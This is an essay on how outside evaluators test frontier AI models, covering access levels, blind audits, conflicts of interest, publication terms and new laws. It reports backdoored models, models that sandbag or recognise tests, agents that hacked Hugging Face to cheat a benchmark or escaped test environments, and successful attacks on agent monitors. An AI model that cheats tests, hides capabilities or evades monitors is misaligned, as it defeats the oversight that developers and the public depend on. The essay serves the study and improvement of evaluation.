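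A common scale would at least let Amazon, Anthropic and the government describe a bypass in the same terms. But the companies being rated are writing it, and it covers only cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, also describes it as mainly a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. A government deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know how bad a rating must be to justify withdrawal, and Anthropic's draft does not specify this.

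## How much access evaluators need

Even with an agreed threshold for failure, evaluators can only look for failures in the parts of a system they can reach. Their access ranges from typing questions into a finished product to working in the developer's office and reading its records. Each increase in access makes some new kind of brittleness visible but also exposes more of the developer's secrets. It is less clear whether evaluators find more with deeper access.

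### Outputs only

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, but can't see how it produced them. This access was enough to expose RoBERTa's trouble with Saisiyat names and many of the jailbreaks of commercial chatbots. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about how the system under audit behaves.

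Testing the finished product also reveals failures that nobody could find by studying the model alone. Most people use a model through a product that adds its own data, filters and tools. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that makes up a refund policy. A model can do well on general tests and still fail this way once connected to a shop's records.

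*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), describes the limits of this kind of access. Evaluators can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter. If a model has a backdoor, it behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in the input, and a tester who never includes the trigger will see nothing wrong. Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately, and they learn little about why it failed.

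### Without the safeguards

Suppose chatbots A and B each answer 1% of harmful requests. In A, the model refuses 90% of them, and a filter catches 90% of the rest. In B, the model never refuses, but the filter catches 99%. They look equally safe from outside, but if an attacker gets past the filters, A will answer 10% of harmful requests and B will answer all of them. An evaluator who can switch the filters off will see that B depends entirely on its filter.

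In the Italian study, Claude Fable 5 often returned nothing, and the outputs alone could not show what it would have answered if it had not been blocked.

Evaluators also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse. Bucknall and colleagues explain that testing this version shows how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and that comparing it with the normal version shows how much the safeguards reduce that harm.

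### Inside the model

Casper and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of access. Grey-box access gives the evaluator some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator everything, including the weights, the network's internal activity as it processes an input, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

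Evaluators can use word probabilities to find failures too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling, as in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. With white-box access, they can also calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. This can produce attacks that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to think of.

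A company that keeps its model's weights secret still has reason to worry about such attacks. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on an open model, then trying the same attacks on the closed ones.

Fine-tuning shows whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only suppressed it. In several studies, further training on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety measures. This brittleness matters a great deal if customers can fine-tune the model or someone steals the weights, but much less if nobody outside the company can retrain it.

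White-box access might also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Finding no pandering in many chats would be weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal. They admit that the methods are imperfect, and a classifier could miss information that the model uses.

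### Training data and records

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to everything that surrounds the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. These materials help an evaluator decide what to test. For example, an auditor with a list of RoBERTa's training languages could have started by testing languages that weren't on it, such as Saisiyat.

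Training data can also show that a skill is narrower than it looks. Bucknall and colleagues mention a well-known demonstration in which GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. The drawing is less impressive given that programmers have posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, and GPT-4 may have trained on them. An evaluator who could search the training data would know whether to expect the skill to carry over to unfamiliar drawings.

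### Staff and internal use

Companies sometimes find failures in new models by using them internally before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. An outsider who saw only released products would probably never have learned of these failures.

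Internal failures can also harm people outside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training instead of just before release.

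Evaluators have begun to get this kind of access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found new vulnerabilities both times. A monitor that fails against a determined agent is brittle in much the same way as a filter that fails against a jailbreak, but customers never get to test the monitor.

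### The four assurance levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear:

| Level | Length | Main access | How far the auditor relies on the company | Feasibility in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Heavily, including written statements about training | Already possible |
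| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some internal workings; samples of training data and logs; incident records; staff interviews | Less, since the auditor reruns some of the company's tests, but deliberate fraud could still escape notice | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Internal workings of all models; authority to examine any area of concern | Much less, since the auditor looks for deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
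| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Hardly at all, since the auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of leading models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well protected without seeing a riskier version made for one customer, or an internal tool with wider permissions.

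*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler scale with three levels and matches it to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper also separates access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed. This is useful because an evaluator might get the full weights but only three days to study them.

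Both scales grade an evaluator's opportunity to find faults. They don't measure its detection rate, which also depends on its skill and tools.

### What happened when researchers planted the flaws

Blind audits test this more directly. Researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, with differing access to the model, to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of the teams' skill.

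Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version and made ten guesses at its behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had another model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58%. It gave the investigator more control over the input than a chat window does, but no view of the model's internal workings.

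Tools that examined the models' internals were less useful. On one group of easier models they raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% on average, but on harder ones they often made no difference or lowered it. With one tool, the overall rate fell to 22%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes hardly used a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Human experts or a stronger model might have done better with the same tools.

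*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) also tested for false alarms. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests. Another team had to identify them, and spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three models that were not sandbagging.

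The same team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the team caught the one it had missed. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Labeling all five as sandbaggers would also have gotten two right, and labeling none would have gotten three right.

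*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a training method that can identify a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. But the auditor needs examples of the behaviour, and so must already suspect it. The researchers did not measure how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. They also say auditors may not have the access it requires.

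These planted flaws all differed from brittleness in the usual sense. A model may pursue a hidden objective quite consistently, for example, whereas a brittle model works until conditions change. The evidence about robustness is therefore indirect, but it seems likely that deeper access helps only evaluators with good enough tools, and that it can also produce more false alarms.

### When the tested system is not the one in use

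Even deep access may be of little use if it is to the wrong version of a model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that when the group now called METR examined GPT-4 before its launch, it said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to judge the risks reliably.

Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues' team spent about 160 hours on its unsuccessful first attempt, which is a week's work for four people. More time would let evaluators design tests for the particular system and rerun any that went wrong.

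The product around a model might change after the test even if the model doesn't. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". A company might relax a filter, add a tool or send some users' questions to a different model, and any of these can make a harmful failure more likely. UK AISI suggests retesting after significant changes, such as giving a model web search or a longer memory for text, and after outside developments, such as the release of new agent software that improves the same model's performance.

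In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose limiting every finding to the version, setting and uses that the evaluator examined. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true, which they say can happen within days or weeks. An evaluation authority could rerun its standing test after each change, within the limits that protect the test from overuse.

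A company could also swap versions deliberately, submitting a cautious model for evaluation and selling a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that would reveal nothing about how the model works. At AAL-2, auditors would also check statistically whether the model they tested matches the one in use.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models.

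### Secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better model designs, halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A leaked design could therefore save a competitor a lot of money. Even a model's word probabilities can help someone work out its size and structure. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, and that evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

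Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, which include testing its security at least once a year and escalating any alert unresolved after 12 hours.

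Some reasons for secrecy are less respectable. Bucknall and colleagues note that a company may keep its training data private partly to avoid copyright claims. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors are the main threat to company secrets, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers, who take what they know with them.

There are several ways to give evaluators deep access without handing over the model:

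- **Remote analysis.** The evaluator runs white-box tests on the company's servers but can't copy the weights. Some results could still let someone reconstruct parts of the model, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.
- **A mock model.** The evaluator develops its tests with full access to a stand-in model and dataset, then submits them to be run on the real ones.
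- **A secure room.** The evaluator works on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long done something similar with nuclear facilities, using more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **A secure enclave.** Google and AVERI piloted this method, which can protect both sides' secrets. Charnock and colleagues say that it still requires everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this sort need to become more efficient before people can rely on them for very large computations.

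Remote analysis and enclaves protect the model, but an evaluator who wants to know why a test was dropped still needs to talk to staff, such as engineers.

### Working inside the company

Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because models that recognise tests could appear safe in tests and then behave differently in use. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having outside evaluators work inside AI companies alongside staff.

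Apollo Research argues for letting outsiders review training runs, though it accepts that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders can. It thinks investigating scheming also takes expertise that companies don't need for building products. An outside group could gather those specialists and use them at several companies. It could also read secret material and publish only its conclusion, so the public wouldn't have to rely only on the company's word. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it would do some of this work itself. It says the plan works only if such reviews become normal across the industry.

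Anthropic put the proposal into practice in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the METR team received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally withholds details of its models' design because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

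OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at the company investigating whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to employees OpenAI authorises. OpenAI may withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because a finding is unfavourable.

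In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this and three similar pilots but says they fall far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. The outsiders can't read the company's internal Slack messages, for example, and none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. These limits matter because much of the value of being inside a company comes from noticing things nobody had agreed to look for.

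The main objection to embedding is the risk of capture, in which evaluators come to serve the industry they are supposed to check. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation already depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and that working inside them, on their terms, will make that dependence seem normal. Payment and publication terms add to the risk. Capture could also happen without pressure from the company, as evaluators who share an office with its engineers gradually adopt their assumptions. Brundage and colleagues see groupthink in close-knit teams, and the evaluators brought in to correct it could then develop it too.

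Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while bank examiners have the legal authority to be there.

Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators will focus on the companies that build AI and neglect the organisations that use it. For example, an evaluator embedded at Epic could have studied the sepsis model's code and training data but might have lacked the hospital records that exposed its failures.

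## Who pays evaluators, who may publish, and whether developers respond

An evaluator that works at a company by invitation has a reason not to upset the company, however much access it gets. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factory inspections in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and then checked the auditors' work.

### An experiment with factory auditors

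Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit an outside environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years running, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile factory cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

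Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state regulator on 473 factories. About half the factories carried on as before. The others got a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
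- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the factories that had kept the old system. The auditors had reported only 7% of factories over the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors were making numbers up.

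Assigned auditors were much more honest:

| | Factory hires the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to repeat visits | 19% | 14% |

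Some invention evidently continued, since 39% is still far above 14%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories they had been assigned to than at those that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

The factories with assigned auditors also became cleaner. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

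The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, which makes sense because factories only slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory, or had the factory's power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

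### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest, but they warn that their results may not carry over to other industries or countries. They also can't say which part of the package worked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but they had not randomised its timing.

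A more basic difference is that anyone with the right instrument can check a chimney reading. An AI evaluator's score can also be checked if it comes from a repeatable test, so an evaluation authority that invented its results would risk being caught. But rerunning a test can't show that an evaluator stopped looking for attacks too soon or left out the languages in which the system does badly. These omissions would be harder to catch than an invented score, and a well-meaning evaluator could make them without noticing.

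Planting faults for evaluators to find could fill some of that gap. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, in which an outside body mixes test cases into an examiner's ordinary work without identifying them. An evaluator who kept missing planted faults would lose work, much as an inaccurate auditor in Gujarat lost pay.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and only some of those could test a model for, say, help with biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would probably suit AI better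 than randomly choosing a new evaluator every year.

### Who pays for evaluations of AI

Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, reporting how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping, identified who ran each evaluation cited in 75 of these cards and who funded the evaluators. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The other 166 or so came from a small number of outside groups that recur across different developers' cards. Developers fund some of the groups that help evaluate them. The rest of these groups' funding comes largely from the same few foundations, companies and governments.

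The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some payments. Developers should test their own models extensively, so a high share of internal testing is not in itself a fault. The reliance on a few outside groups is more worrying, because a problem that one group's methods miss could go unreported in several companies' system cards. A group that loses one funder's support may also have few alternatives.

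OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money, free use of its models or both, and that some decline. The company never makes payment depend on the results. This rules out the most direct kind of pressure, which factories in Gujarat could apply by tying an auditor's fee to the report's findings. But auditors there also had a subtler reason to be lenient, because a factory could hire somebody else the next year if they reported high pollution.

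Evaluators that decline payment can still have conflicts of interest. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their models. It has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that checks safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths. Such ties may be hard to avoid in so small a field, but readers can at least allow for the ones an evaluator discloses.

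Other ties are easier to avoid. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Accenture was already promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. Neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest, and when NPR asked about it, Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

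### Taking the choice away from the company

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system similar to the Gujarat experiment. A law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex work. A separately governed administrator would then choose the evaluator and pay it. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

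Other industries already have parts of this. American public companies must fund the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the US government's review of their products. Kalkar and colleagues contrast these with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank could take a bundle of risky mortgages from agency to agency until one gave it a top rating.

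A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms. The board members' contracts are with the trust, not Meta, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust.

Under the proposal, evaluators would get no extra pay for a favourable result. They would also get none for finding more failures, because a bounty for every failure would reward false alarms. Gujarat's bonus avoided this by rewarding agreement with the repeat readings, so an auditor who exaggerated a factory's pollution lost money too.

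### Who may publish

An honest finding is of little use to buyers if the developer can keep it private. In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. The contracts require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything from the work, and they make anything assessors produce using an unreleased model confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several groups, including METR and Apollo Research, have published after such a review.

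A company has fair reasons to want both checks, since it may need to protect a trade secret and an evaluator may have made a mistake. But a company doesn't need a veto to correct an error, because it could publish a reply. Readers also can't tell from the published reports whether an evaluator ever softened a sentence to get approval. If a company abandons a model after a bad test, the results could stay confidential for a long time, although other developers might learn a lot from them.

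Evaluators can disclose the conditions they worked under even when they can't disclose everything they saw. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for reporting those conditions and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, used it to report on its evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four, and it had already cut back what it planned to test. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The disclosure gives readers a reason to put less weight on a clean result.

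Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks SecureBio accepted the short deadline because evaluators have little choice. He told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

### The evaluators' own conditions

In September 2026, after several companies had said that they would let evaluators work inside them, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the textbook author. The letter sets out five conditions:

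- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never tie payment to findings.
- Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect such things as security, privacy and intellectual property.
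- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

Existing arrangements do not meet this standard. Accenture's other work for Anthropic seems to break the condition on outside business, unless that work counts as insignificant. OpenAI's 2025 contracts gave it more control over publication than a right to time-limited redactions would. Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation groups and would benefit from better terms, but that is hardly a reason to think the terms are wrong.

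The five conditions leave a large gap because the company still decides which evaluators to invite and could pick the group it expects to be most lenient. Inviting several groups makes this harder but may not prevent it. Gujarat's rules required factories to change auditors every few years, and the auditors still competed to be lenient.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want evaluators inside a company to publish a detailed report at least every three months and to state whether any redactions affect the conclusions. They also want the company to publish a reply saying which recommendations it will follow, and to report on its progress.

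### Taking part without being in charge

An evaluator that gets good terms for one report may still be unable to produce the next. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes the authority to design an evaluation from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, money and access to the model. The paper examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes.

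In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped analyse the results. The report lists its staff as co-authors, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. The African projects that designed an evaluation without controlling its infrastructure were at most partly independent.

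These findings come from published documents, which may leave things out, and Adan and colleagues accept that the record doesn't settle whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise alone. The distinction still matters for finding brittleness, because a Kiswahili speaker who reads a strange answer will often want to try the question another way. If somebody else runs the model, the speaker has to ask them to do it and may get no reply before the exercise ends. Kiswahili was one of the languages in which Facebook failed to flag posts promoting al-Shabaab, so a serious failure in Kiswahili could plausibly go unnoticed.

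The same reasoning applies to richer evaluators who depend on free credits to use a company's models. Adan and colleagues count these credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. They count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

The most direct evidence on this is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on leading AI models between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings.

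Most of these did not call for a company to respond. The researchers picked out 211 that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

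Governments did little more. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in one case.

The study could miss fixes that companies made without announcing them. It counted a response only if the company described a specific measure, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the finding. A company that retrained its model after reading five critical reports, but named none of them, would count as having ignored all five. It might also have a decent reason for keeping quiet, since a detailed account of a fix can help attackers look for what the fix missed.

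The 25 documented responses, or 14%, are a minimum. If companies had also quietly dealt with half of the other 154 findings, the true share would be 57%, but nobody knows whether half is a reasonable guess. Companies may also have judged some findings less serious than the researchers did, as Anthropic did with the bypass that Amazon found. The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently.

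Some developer responses are on record. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and Anthropic introduced a new classifier after the Fable 5 dispute. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the harm a malicious user could do with it. After the review, OpenAI changed its procedure, listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. The review changed a test and not the model, but it shows that a company can publicly credit outsiders' advice without much difficulty.

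When a developer repairs a flaw without announcing it, a hospital or bank that reads about the flaw can't tell whether the version it uses still has it. Even an announced repair may not work. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, could not confirm that OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5 worked.

Retesting would answer the objection better than searching for announcements. In Gujarat, the researchers went back and measured the factories' pollution rather than asking whether they had cleaned up. Somebody could repeat the tests behind the 179 findings on current models, and an evaluation authority that had kept its tests could do so cheaply. This would show whether the reported failures still occurred, but it would reveal little about whether slightly different attacks would work. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to retest after every correction and check that it hasn't broken something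 else.

The Gujarat example also suggests why developers might rarely respond. The factories that cut their pollution were the ones at risk of losing their electricity. There has been only one binding action in 211 cases, so AI companies have had little to fear from an unfavourable report except bad publicity.

### What the law requires

Several governments passed or began to enforce relevant laws in 2026, but few of them yet require companies to let outsiders test their models. California's SB 813, passed in September, lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers of AI. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law doesn't require any developer to use a verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

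Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. NPR's statement in September that no law mandated outside evaluation was therefore true only of duties already in force. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. But the developer must "retain" the auditor, according to the law's text as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, which suggests that the developer will choose the auditor. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, including that the developer publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. On that wording, an auditor could perhaps do the job by checking that a company follows its framework, without attacking a model.

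Congress could change this before 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. A separate draft bill would also license evaluators but would override some state AI laws.

The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. Six companies promised in September to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and they have since agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 3, 2026). The commitment remains voluntary, and each company can presumably choose its own auditor.

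The European Union has the strongest powers. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). This is closer to the position of Gujarat's regulator, which could act on what the auditors found. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.
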